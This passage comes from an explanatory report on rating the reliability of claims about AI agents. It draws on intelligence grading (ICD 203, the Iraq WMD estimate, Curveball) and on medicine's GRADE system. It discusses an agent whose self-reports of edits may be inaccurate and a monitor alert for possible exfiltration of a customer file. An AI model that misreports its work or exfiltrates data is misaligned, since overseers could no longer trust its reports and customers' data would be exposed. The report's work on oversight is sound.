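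The tool should therefore grade the claim that the contract reached the lawyer's mail server, and name the gateway as the main evidence. The agent's E rating is still useful for judging the other claims in its message. If the agent also wrote that it had removed the confidential pages, the gateway's hash would show which version was sent, but someone would have to open that version to check whether the pages were gone. Labelling the whole message "confirmed" would wrongly imply that the gateway's evidence also supports the claim about the pages.

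The gateway's record of the email must also be independent of the harness. If the gateway's log copies a "sent" status from the harness, the two records have one origin and the claim should get a 6. False corroboration of this kind also affected intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

The confirmed email should count as one correct statement in the agent's record, but the overseer shouldn't build that record only from claims that are easy to check. If it checks only deliveries, it will learn how accurately the agent reports deliveries, but not how accurately the agent describes its own edits.

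#### Whether a good record survives an update

An informant's reliability usually changes slowly enough that past reports help predict how reliable the next one will be. But a software update can suddenly change a log's accuracy, and a fix may not last, as with the gaps in Copilot Studio's audit log.

A log can become less accurate even when its own software stays the same, as SWE-agent's did when the model changed from Claude Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.5. For statements the agent writes itself, a new model is close to being a new source. Reports of a measured error rate should therefore include the harness version, model, settings and kind of entry tested.

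Resetting everything to F after each update would be safe but wasteful, since many updates change nothing relevant. An overseer could instead keep the old results but give them less weight:

estimated error rate = (new errors + w × old errors) / (new checks + w × old checks)

Here w is between 0 and 1. Suppose a log had 2 errors in 1,000 checks before an update and has 3 errors in 50 checks after it. With w = 1, the old and new results count equally and the estimate is 5/1,050, or about 0.5%, which hides what looks like a new fault. With w = 0, the estimate is 6%, based only on the 50 checks after the update. With w = 0.05, it is 3.1/100, or 3.1%.

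No formula can give the right w for an update whose effects are unknown. A firm that has measured the accuracy of its logs across several updates can see how much it usually changes and choose w accordingly. Until then, it would be better to report the old and new results separately, for example "2 errors in 1,000 checks before the update; 3 in 50 since". The overseer can also rerun the same known events on every new version, which an intelligence service can rarely do with an informant.

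## Stating likelihood and confidence separately: lessons from intelligence failures

The Admiralty Code grades one report at a time. When US intelligence analysts draw a conclusion from many reports, they may rate both its likelihood, which is the probability that it is true, and their confidence, which is how solid the basis for that probability is.

### Two coins

Suppose a laboratory has flipped coin A 10,000 times and got 5,000 heads. Nobody has examined coin B, which may be bent or have two heads. If we have no reason to favour either side of coin B, our best estimate of the chance of heads is 50% for both coins, but our confidence is high for A and low for B.

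Someone who has to bet on the next flip can treat the two coins alike. The difference appears when new evidence arrives. If every possible bias was equally plausible at the start, the estimate after h heads in n flips is

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose each coin now lands heads 8 times in 10 flips. The estimate for B rises from 50% to 9/12, or 75%. The estimate for A becomes 5,009/10,012, which is still 50.0%.

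*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) makes the same point about advice to a president. For a decision that can't wait, "between 0 and 100 percent" and "50 percent" amount to the same odds. If the decision can wait, the wide range is a reason to collect more information first, while the single figure may come from a careful study that more work would hardly change.

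### The rules in Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), governs how US intelligence analysts state both ratings. ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has since amended it on matters such as annual training. The version in force has seven bands of likelihood, each with two permitted terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
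|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI's directive has no such table for confidence. It lets analysts base confidence on their logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of their sources, and on their understanding of the topic. It mentions "high confidence" as an example but doesn't define any level. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so an analyst would write "The agent probably sent the file. We have low confidence in this judgement because only one log records it."

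ODNI also wants analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, state any assumptions a judgement depends on, and name developments that would change the judgement. These details are probably more useful to readers than the confidence level, because readers can check them.

The numbers in the table address a problem that Sherman Kent described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951, the Board of National Estimates, on which Kent sat, oversaw an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65-35 in favour, but the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

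A CIA survey of analysts and policy officials shows the same problem with this phrase. Analysts most often read it as 60% and policy officials as 70%, but only about half of each group gave a figure within 10 points of their group's most common answer.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied words to numbers, much like the directive's. His "probable" ran from about 63% to 87%, whereas ODNI's runs from 55% to 80%, so even an official word needs its scale printed beside it. Publishing a scale may not be enough to get analysts to use it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote or edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage did, though this is one person's memory.

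### "High confidence" about Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and expanding some of them. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of those programmes.

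After the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, searches found no active programmes to make weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The commission blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee had already found that major judgements were "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (reported in Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004).

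Readers of the estimate could not tell what "high confidence" meant. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, offer two readings. The analysts may have thought the judgement was about 90% likely, or they may have thought it was only about 60% likely and used "high confidence" to mean that most of them agreed it was more likely than not. Those readings could have led to very different debates about going to war, but hardly anyone asked at the time which was right.

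#### Curveball

The judgement on biological weapons shows how the rating became inflated. According to the Commission's report, the judgement rested mainly on a single human source, an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, who later turned out to be a fabricator. German intelligence handled him, and US analysts could not question him directly.

One American, a Defense Department official assigned to the CIA, did meet Curveball in May 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The official was apparently there to look for physical signs of a biological weapons accident or of vaccination, and the result was "inconclusive". He worried that Curveball had a hangover and might be an alcoholic, and was surprised that Curveball spoke excellent English, because the Germans had told the Americans he didn't. By early 2001, German intelligence was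 warning the CIA that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. Other intelligence contradicted some of what he had reported.

These warnings came well before the October 2002 estimate. The Commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service, which handled Curveball's reporting on the American side, had not tried to validate it. The Commission also found that analysts resisted information that might undermine Curveball because his account supported what they already assumed.

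Repetition made the evidence look stronger than it was, since a claim from one informant still has only one source however many briefings repeat it. The Commission criticised the President's daily briefings for attention-grabbing headlines and "repetition of questionable data", which overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its programmes.

According to Arms Control Today, both investigations also found that analysts assumed Iraq was hiding banned weapons and therefore dismissed evidence that it had none. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the suspicion was reasonable. But once analysts attribute every failed search to concealment, no search can lower their confidence that the weapons exist.

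Separate ratings for likelihood and confidence might not have prevented the error. The Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and the analysts believed what they wrote. They could have rated the claim "very likely" and their confidence "high" and been wrong about both. A description of the basis for the judgement would have been harder to exaggerate. In October 2002, the analysts could truthfully have written, "This judgement depends mainly on one informant, whom we have not questioned and whose reports we have not validated", and readers would have known what to ask next.

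Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was that they "did not rigorously ask themselves how confident they were", rather than their conclusion about the weapons (quoted in Friedman and Zeckhauser).

### What changed in the format

A paper from the National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released in 2024, traces how the agencies responded. Estimates in the early 2000s, including the one on Iraq, had increasingly stated confidence levels without clearly defining them. In 2004, Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty and confidence. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, then added a text box headed "What We Mean When We Say" to all its products, listing its terms and the criteria for each.

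The 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to give a confidence level and explain it, but again did not define the levels. Agencies used different criteria. All of them put most weight on source quality, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior officials complained that they could not follow sentences containing both a likelihood and a confidence level. Under guidance issued in 2013, analysts writing the most important products were to separate the two, and the 2015 directive made this a rule for all agencies.

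Stating likelihood and confidence separately did not end the confusion. The university's paper found that agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018 and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products. If they did, the label is little more useful than the B2 rating that Army officers gave to three-quarters of the reports they rated. The paper's four options were better guidance, a more rigorous concept, a replacement, or no change.

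Analysts can also state a confidence level but omit the likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises a later estimate on Iran for this. The agencies assessed with high confidence that Iranian military entities "were working" to develop nuclear weapons, but did not say how likely this was. If they were not certain, they should have written "it is virtually certain that" or whatever likelihood they had in mind.

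### What people do with "low confidence"

When used well, a low confidence rating can restrain action without changing the estimated likelihood. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. By Hayden's account, which Friedman and Zeckhauser retell, the reactor almost certainly belonged to a weapons programme. But analysts had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon, so Hayden gave the judgement "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, which such weak evidence could not establish. He decided not to strike, though he did not conclude that the reactor was harmless. The reactor was also years away from producing weapons-grade material, so waiting carried little risk.

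Public debate has treated confidence levels less carefully. In a 2021 assessment of the origin of COVID-19, four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence, while the FBI favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence. In February 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Department of Energy had also come to favour a laboratory leak, with low confidence. The article gave the confidence level, but its headline said only that the department now considered a leak the most likely origin.

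The CIA followed in January 2025, when it publicly assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was "more likely than a natural origin", and said that both remained plausible. If those are the only two possibilities, the CIA was claiming only that the probability of a research-related origin was above 50%. Senator Tom Cotton welcomed this as a finding that a lab leak was the most plausible explanation, and said that the most important thing now was to make China pay. His account kept the comparison but omitted the CIA's low confidence in it. The CIA had also put likelihood and confidence in one sentence, which Directive 203 forbids in analytic products, although this was a statement to the press.

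In June 2025, officials made the opposite mistake. After US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. The agency described the assessment as preliminary and low-confidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the low confidence when he dismissed it, and he and President Trump maintained that the strikes had obliterated the sites.

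Low confidence that the strikes caused a short delay is not evidence that they caused a long one. Nobody had yet inspected the sites, which weakened the agency's estimate as much as any early claim that the strikes had destroyed them. The low-confidence label was not a good reason to revise the estimate, but the CIA's director soon provided one by citing new intelligence of severe damage.

In the COVID-19 case people kept the conclusion and dropped the confidence level, while in the Iranian case they used the confidence level to reject the conclusion. Someone reading a monitoring tool's "low confidence" alert could do either, depending on whether they want the agent to be guilty.

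### Whether the two ratings can be independent

The National Intelligence University paper gives "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as an example of a nonsensical pairing. Hayden's briefing on Syria came close to that pairing, and Friedman and Zeckhauser treat it as a model of why the distinction matters. Much of this disagreement comes from the word "confidence", which Friedman and Zeckhauser divide into three ideas:

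| Meaning of confidence | Question it answers | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | How much does the judgement depend on evidence about this case, and how much on prior belief? | Justifying an action to others |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How far apart are the probabilities that sensible analysts could give? | Finding the source of a disagreement |
| Responsiveness | How much could the estimate change with further work in the time available? | Deciding whether to wait |

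If confidence means the range of reasonable opinion, a very high likelihood does limit how low it can be. Suppose an analyst is unsure which probability q the evidence justifies, but the average over the plausible values is 0.99. The average of 1 − q is then 0.01. By a standard result, Markov's inequality, the chance that q is 0.5 or less can be at most

0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02

So there is at most a 2% chance that the right estimate is 50% or lower. But if the average is 0.5, q could be 0 or 1 with equal probability. A "roughly even chance" is therefore compatible with any amount of disagreement, unlike "almost certain", which allows very little.

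The reliability of the evidence has no such limit. A doctor can be nearly sure that a patient doesn't have a rare disease without running any tests, simply because the disease is rare. Hayden's judgement similarly drew more on context than on direct evidence of a weapons programme. "Almost certainly, low confidence" therefore makes sense if "confidence" refers to the reliability of the evidence, but a reader can't tell which meaning the writer chose.

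#### What readers do in experiments

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested whether readers distinguish likelihood from confidence. Their first experiment had 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and their second had 624. Both the analysts and the other participants consistently confused likelihood with confidence.

If a reader keeps likelihood and confidence separate, a lower confidence level should widen the range of probabilities around an estimate without moving its centre. But for the participants, the confidence terms moved the centre more than they changed the width. A reader who did the same with coin B would hear "50%, low confidence" and conclude that heads was less likely than tails.

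Participants also had trouble with likelihood terms. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when the researchers asked for a best estimate and for upper and lower bounds at different points in the experiment. Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires, may reduce the confusion, but it doesn't tell readers what the terms mean.

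Friedman and Zeckhauser found more encouraging results when they replaced the single label with plain statements. They gave 223 national security officials three scenarios, including a proposed raid to free hostages. Each scenario gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building, and stated whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The researchers varied all four at random.

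Each of the four affected how the officials judged the proposals. The possibility that further work would change the estimate had at least twice as much effect on willingness to delay as on any other answer, which is where a careful reader should use it. The officials rated their agreement with gathering more information first on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Further work could change the estimate | Further work is unlikely to change it |
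|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When more information could change the estimate, disagreement made no significant difference. When it could not, the officials were clearly more willing to act if the analysts agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on all three kinds of confidence. They gave the same rating for all three only 17% of the time. Their ratings also differed in consistent ways from one question to another, which random answers would not produce.

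These results don't refute Irwin and Mandel's. The officials never had to estimate the probability after reading the scenario, so some of them may have treated "little reliable evidence" as a sign that the hostages were probably elsewhere. That would have lowered their support for the raid just as a separate concern about the evidence would. But the pattern on delay is hard to explain if they didn't distinguish confidence from likelihood. The most plausible reading of both studies is that people confuse the confidence labels "low" and "high" with likelihood, and do better when a sentence describes what is weak about the evidence.

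This supports stating likelihood and confidence separately, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend, but not the usual practice of giving confidence only as a label. A reader who sees only "low confidence" has to guess whether the evidence is thin, the analysts disagree or better evidence is expected.

### Saying how far an estimate could move

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers put the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and settled on fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that four of the figures he heard (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) average 69%. If the estimates deserved equal weight, fifty-fifty was too low. The lowest estimate came from a team told to be sceptical, so it arguably deserved less weight.

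They suggest that analysts give a decision-maker one probability and one account of how it might change. Their invented examples all start from a 70% chance that bin Laden was there:

| Prospects for the next month | Possible estimates at the end of it |
|---|---|
| Nothing new to collect | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely |
| Some useful reports | 5% chance of falling to 0; 20% chance of falling to 50%; 75% chance of rising to 80% |
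| Evidence that may settle the question | 15% chance of falling to 0; 35% chance of rising to 100%; 50% chance of staying at 70% |

In every row, the possible estimates must average 70% when weighted by their probabilities, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise already have a reason to raise it today. But waiting is worth much more in the last row than in the first, so the rows could lead to different decisions. By April 2011, officials had used up nearly every way of learning about the compound. Their evidence was still circumstantial, but waiting another month would have taught them little and given the occupants more time to leave.

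### "Probably exfiltration, low confidence"

Suppose an agent opens customers.csv and connects to an unfamiliar server, and a monitoring tool reports "probably exfiltration, low confidence". Exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation without permission. On ODNI's scale, "probably" means a 55–80% chance; suppose the tool's estimate is 65%. The manager who receives the alert must decide whether to cut off the agent's network access.

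Say that an hour without access would cost $500 in delayed work and prevent $50,000 of further harm if the agent really is sending out customer data. Cutting it off is worthwhile if

p × $50,000 > $500

or whenever p is above 1%. Low confidence is no reason to hesitate here. Even if the estimate later fell to 20%, the pause would have been the right decision. An action that is hard to undo, such as accusing the employee who set up the agent, is a different matter. Like Bush's decision on Syria, it calls for evidence about the case itself, and a probability of 65% that comes mostly from how such connections usually turn out would not be enough.

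The tool should never multiply likelihood by confidence. If it converted "low confidence" into 0.3, it would score a leak with a likelihood of 0.65 at 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195 and file it under "very unlikely". For Coin B, the same rule would give heads 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and tails 0.15, which wrongly implies that the coin would usually land on neither. Low confidence doesn't make an event less likely, so a dashboard that hides low-confidence alerts by default may hide some of the most likely and most harmful events.

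What the manager needs from the confidence rating is its reason, and whether waiting would help. The alert could state:

"We estimate a 65% chance that customers.csv left the firm. The harness log shows the connection, but nobody has a record of what the agent sent. The network log should arrive by 15:00 and will probably settle the question."

The tool's developers can check this wording against the averaging rule. If the log has a two-thirds chance of raising the estimate to 95% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 5%, the average is 65%, which matches the current estimate. If they think the log has a 90% chance of confirming a leak, 65% is too low and they should raise it before the log arrives.

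Some alerts will rest on too little evidence to support a single probability. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, written about climate reports, proposes giving a set of nested probability ranges, with higher confidence in the wider ones. A monitoring tool might report low confidence that the chance of a leak is between 60% and 70%, but high confidence that it is above 10%. The second statement is less precise, but it is enough to justify cutting off the agent's access if the threshold for doing so is 1%.

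If the evidence doesn't support even a wide probability range, the tool should report the claim as unknown and give no probability. Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events that nobody can rule out but whose odds nobody can estimate. If the tool reported such a claim as "50%, low confidence", a manager might compare it with alerts whose probabilities came from evidence.

When the network log arrives, the tool should display the new figure and explain why it changed. ODNI requires analysts to explain the change whenever a major judgement differs from one they have already published. A manager who reads "Raised from 65% to 95% at 15:04: the network log shows an upload the size of customers.csv" can see that the tool has new evidence and has not simply repeated the first alert with a higher figure.

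## Grading a body of evidence: how medicine does it and where its grades failed

A network log may be enough to settle whether an agent leaked one file, but a claim about what an agent tends to do, such as "it tests its edits", depends on many runs and perhaps on several studies of unequal quality. Medical researchers have the same problem when ten trials of a drug give ten different results. Their most widely used system for grading evidence is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization (WHO). Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of medical research, requires GRADE in all its reviews.

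### From study design to a grade

In *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) set out four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers choose a starting level based on study design. Randomised trials start at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Observational studies start at low because people who got the treatment may already have differed from those who didn't, a problem known as confounding.

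Reviewers then look for five problems:

| Reason to rate down | Question | Example from the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the way researchers ran the studies have skewed the results? | A surgeon who knew which patients had had back surgery rated how well they were doing |
| Inconsistency | Do the results differ for reasons nobody can explain? | Five studies disagreed about how much probiotics shorten diarrhoea |
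| Indirectness | Do the studies match the question? | Most trials of a heart treatment happened to enrol people who also had diabetes |
| Imprecision | Is the range of plausible results too wide? | Flight stockings might cut superficial vein clots by 82% or increase them by 13% |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable studies missing? | Fourteen small trials, mostly with industry involvement, all seemed to favour one haemorrhoid treatment |

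A serious problem usually lowers the grade by one level and a very serious one by two. Some reviewers use a newer tool, ROBINS-I, with which observational studies also start at high. These studies should then normally lose two levels for confounding, which brings them down to low, the grade they would have started at without ROBINS-I.

Evidence can also be rated up for three reasons, mainly when it comes from observational studies. The first is a large effect. Cyclists who wore helmets had about a third of the odds of a head injury, and confounding is unlikely to explain such a big difference. The second is a dose-response pattern, as when higher doses of the painkiller rofecoxib went with more heart problems. The third applies when the likely biases would have hidden the effect. For example, death rates were higher in for-profit hospitals even though their patients were probably less ill.

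Reviewers give each outcome its own grade. In Schünemann and colleagues' example of compression stockings on long flights, the evidence is high-certainty for preventing clots without symptoms, moderate for superficial vein clots, and low for swelling, which the researchers had measured poorly. A single grade for stockings would be inaccurate, as would a single grade for an agent whose emails all pass through a gateway but whose file edits appear only in its own log.

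The grade also doesn't settle what anyone should do. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* describes rating certainty and rating the strength of a recommendation as separate processes. Reviewers rate certainty, while a guideline panel rates the strength of the recommendation and also weighs harms, costs and what patients want.

### What the certainty is about

GRADE originally defined certainty as confidence that the estimate of an effect is correct. But an estimate is almost never exactly right, so it was unclear how far off it could be before a "high" grade was wrong. In *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017) gave the official answer that reviewers rate their certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range.

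Their example is an imaginary drug that prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 2.0%. If the drug is cheap and harmless, doctors might recommend it for any reduction above 0.5%. The whole interval is above that threshold, so certainty is high if there are no other problems. If the drug also causes heart attacks in 0.5% of patients, doctors might want a stroke reduction of at least 1% before recommending it. The interval spans that threshold, so certainty falls to moderate. Because the same data can receive different grades, a grade means little unless the reader knows which threshold it refers to.

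By 2025, GRADE's guidance was scattered over 20 years of papers. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) describes that guidance as out of date and poorly organised, and proposes a simplified version called Core GRADE. Several of the changes it makes matter for anyone borrowing the method.

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) limits reviewers to two thresholds, either no effect at all or the smallest effect that patients would consider important. If the estimate is above the threshold for importance, reviewers rate their certainty that the effect is important. If it is below, they rate their certainty that there is little or no effect. They lower the rating when the confidence interval crosses the threshold, usually by two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In one review, a lower dose of steroids for inflamed blood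 vessels appeared to prevent 21 deaths per 1,000 patients, but the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. An interval that wide would make the evidence low-certainty even if the trials were otherwise perfect.

Each level of certainty has a matching sentence. A treatment "has" an important benefit at high certainty, "likely has" one at moderate and "may have" one at low. At very low certainty, reviewers write that they are very uncertain. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that reviewers also use this wording when they can't decide whether to lower the certainty by one level or two, by asking whether "likely" or "may" would give readers the right impression.

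*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps only two of the three reasons to rate up, a large effect and a dose-response pattern. Reviewers now consider the direction of bias when they decide whether to rate down. The paper also gives a rule for evidence that includes studies at both low and high risk of bias. If the high-risk studies carry most of the weight, reviewers normally rate down. If there is enough low-risk evidence and the two groups disagree, reviewers discard the high-risk studies and don't rate down for bias. If the two groups agree, reviewers keep all the studies, because the flaws evidently had little effect on the results.

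### Where the grades failed

To be useful, a "high certainty" grade should be one that different reviewers give to the same evidence, and findings with that grade should hold up. Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested both in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, using the version of GRADE that US government review centres apply. As reference points, they used the final estimates from large bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded high. Pairs of researchers then graded 160 bodies of evidence as they stood before later studies were published.

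Agreement between the graders was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.68). They gave 17 of the 160 a high grade, 68 a moderate grade, 51 a low grade and 24 the lowest grade.

The researchers then checked whether each estimate had stayed stable as new studies appeared. They compared the results with a survey in which producers and users of reviews said how often they expected estimates with each grade to stay stable. Estimates with a high grade stayed stable less often than expected, and those with low grades did so more often. Only estimates with a moderate grade roughly matched expectations.

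The grades were also poor at separating stable estimates from unstable ones. If one estimate of each kind were picked at random, the stable one would have the better grade only 56% to 58% of the time, counting ties as half and depending on the definition of stability. Chance alone would give 50%. However, the sample included only topics that eventually produced high-certainty evidence, which may have made the low grades look too strict.

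Earlier research had found that 20% of high-certainty findings changed substantially as new studies came in. To look for the cause, Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues (2018), in *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common*, drew 100 Cochrane reviews at random, each with a high-certainty finding about an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death. They then applied trial sequential analysis, which checks whether the pooled trials contain enough data for a reliable conclusion, given that reviewers may retest the data each time a trial is added.

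In 38 of the 100 reviews, the finding had a raised risk of being a false positive or a false negative. The researchers regraded those findings and concluded that 74% should not have been rated high under existing guidance. So the reviewers had misapplied GRADE in roughly 28 reviews, while in about 10 they had followed the guidance and the risk remained.

Findings about harms were affected much more often than findings about benefits (47% versus 12%). Small differences and low numbers of events predicted the problem. This is a concern for grading agent safety, because serious failures are usually rare, and "high" grades were least reliable for evidence about rare events.

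#### Strong advice on weak evidence

Grading certainty separately from the strength of recommendations also did not work as intended. GRADE's guidance warns panels against making strong recommendations when certainty is low or very low. Alexander and colleagues (2014), in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, examined all WHO guidelines from January 2007 to December 2012. The 43 guidelines that graded both certainty and strength contained 456 recommendations. Of these, 289 were strong, and 160 of those (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

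Some of these recommendations may have been sensible, since GRADE lists five situations that can justify a strong recommendation on weak evidence. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis*, a guideline that made such recommendations, mentions two of them, a serious threat to health and a choice between similar options when one is clearly less risky or less costly. Its panel thought nearly all patients would accept an extra pill to avoid the weight gain. A manager reasons similarly when cutting off an agent's network access on slim evidence, because a data leak would do much more harm than an hour's delay.

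Other strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence are harder to defend. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* lists the reasons for such recommendations. One is that people already use the intervention widely and nobody has seen harm from it, which is close to treating a lack of research as evidence of safety. A follow-up study of WHO guidelines, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, found that these recommendations were often inconsistent with GRADE's guidance.

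A doctor who reads only "WHO strongly recommends" can't tell whether the evidence is strong or the panel was worried about something serious. A red alert from a monitoring tool is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the alert is almost certainly correct, or that the consequences would be severe if it were, and the person on duty needs to know which.

### How a review became "masks don't work"

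In January 2023, Cochrane published an update of *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, which covered masks among other measures. When the reviewers pooled nine trials of masks in the community, people in the mask groups had 0.95 times the risk of a flu-like or COVID-like illness (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections, the figure was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42). The reviewers graded both results as moderate certainty and concluded that wearing masks "probably makes little or no difference".

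Many commentators took this as proof that masks don't work. The lead author, Tom Jefferson, told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence" that masks made any difference, and a New York Times columnist repeated the remark. Even NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, said the review reported that masking "is not beneficial", although it added that the authors had urged caution.

In March 2023, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading "inaccurate and misleading" in *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'*. The trials tested programmes that encouraged people to wear masks, and the results were inconclusive. The trials could not show whether a mask protects its wearer, partly because many participants didn't wear one. In the trial with the most weight, 42.3% of the mask group and 13.3% of the comparison group wore masks.

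A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a mask cuts the wearer's risk by 30% and protects nobody else, and that wearers and non-wearers are otherwise alike. The risk in the mask group, relative to the comparison group, would be

(1 − 0.3 × 0.423) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.133) ≈ 0.91

If a mask prevented three infections in ten, a mask programme would therefore appear to prevent one in eleven. The pooled result for flu-like illness is compatible with an effect of that size and with no effect.

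Soares-Weiser apologised for the wording of the plain-language summary, which said the reviewers were uncertain "whether wearing masks" helps, and asked the reviewers to change it. They never did, and Cochrane stopped asking in June 2024. *Cochrane U-turn on masks*, a post from Jefferson's side in the newsletter Trust the Evidence, accuses her of undermining the review under outside pressure.

Jefferson's defenders had a point about the wording, since 19 of 20 recent Cochrane reviews with no statistically significant benefit had described the result in similar terms. But this suggests a fault in Cochrane's house style more than it supports the conclusion. An interval from 0.72 to 1.42 runs from a 28% reduction in infections to a 42% increase. If both would matter to patients, Core GRADE's later rule would usually lower the grade by two levels, changing "probably" to "may".

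Lowering the grade would still not have fixed the larger problem: the grade and the headline were about different claims. The reviewers graded evidence about encouraging people to wear masks, but the public took the grade as a verdict on masks themselves. A manager could make the same mistake with a monitoring report, by reading "testing doesn't help" when the claim graded was "the firm told the agent to run tests, and bugs did not fall".

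### The reply from GRADE's defenders

Schünemann and colleagues describe a GRADE rating as a judgement made within a transparent structure, and GRADE's developers have never presented the system as a measuring instrument. Reviewers have to justify every change of level, so two people who disagree about a rating can find out whether they disagree about bias, say, or about precision. They could not do this if the rating were an unexplained "high".

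The defenders can also blame misuse for much of the damage, since most of the suspect "high" grades that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found broke the existing rules. Core GRADE's simpler instructions are meant to reduce such errors. Nobody has yet repeated the 2015 or 2018 tests on grades assigned under the new rules, so it is too early to say whether they work.

A more technical defence is that Gartlehner and colleagues tested whether estimates stayed stable, but since 2017 a grade has referred to a threshold. If the stroke drug's estimated benefit fell from 1.3% to 0.9%, a drop of almost a third, "more than 0.5%" would still be true, so the high grade would have been right by the newer definition.

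This is a good answer in theory, but many researchers still use the old meaning of "high certainty". *Synergy or Dominance?*, a 2026 review of caffeine and exercise, defines it as meaning that further studies are unlikely to change the estimate. *Pulmonary Telerehabilitation in COPD Patients*, from 2025, wrongly assigns levels by counting satisfied criteria, with five for high, four for moderate and three for low. This method ignores both the starting level and the rule that one very serious flaw can lower the rating by two levels.

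The structure is much easier to defend than the labels. A list of five questions, with a written answer to each, would have helped even where the final grade was wrong, and it is the part most worth borrowing for grading claims about agents.

### Grading "it tests its edits in at least 80% of tasks"

GRADE's developers designed it for health care. Applying it to an AI agent is this report's own idea. Nobody has tested the method, and the figures in the example are invented.

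Suppose a firm wants to know whether its coding agent runs a check after its last edit in at least 80% of the tasks in which it changes code. The tool then has to rate the certainty that the true rate meets that 80% threshold, which is easier than establishing the exact rate.

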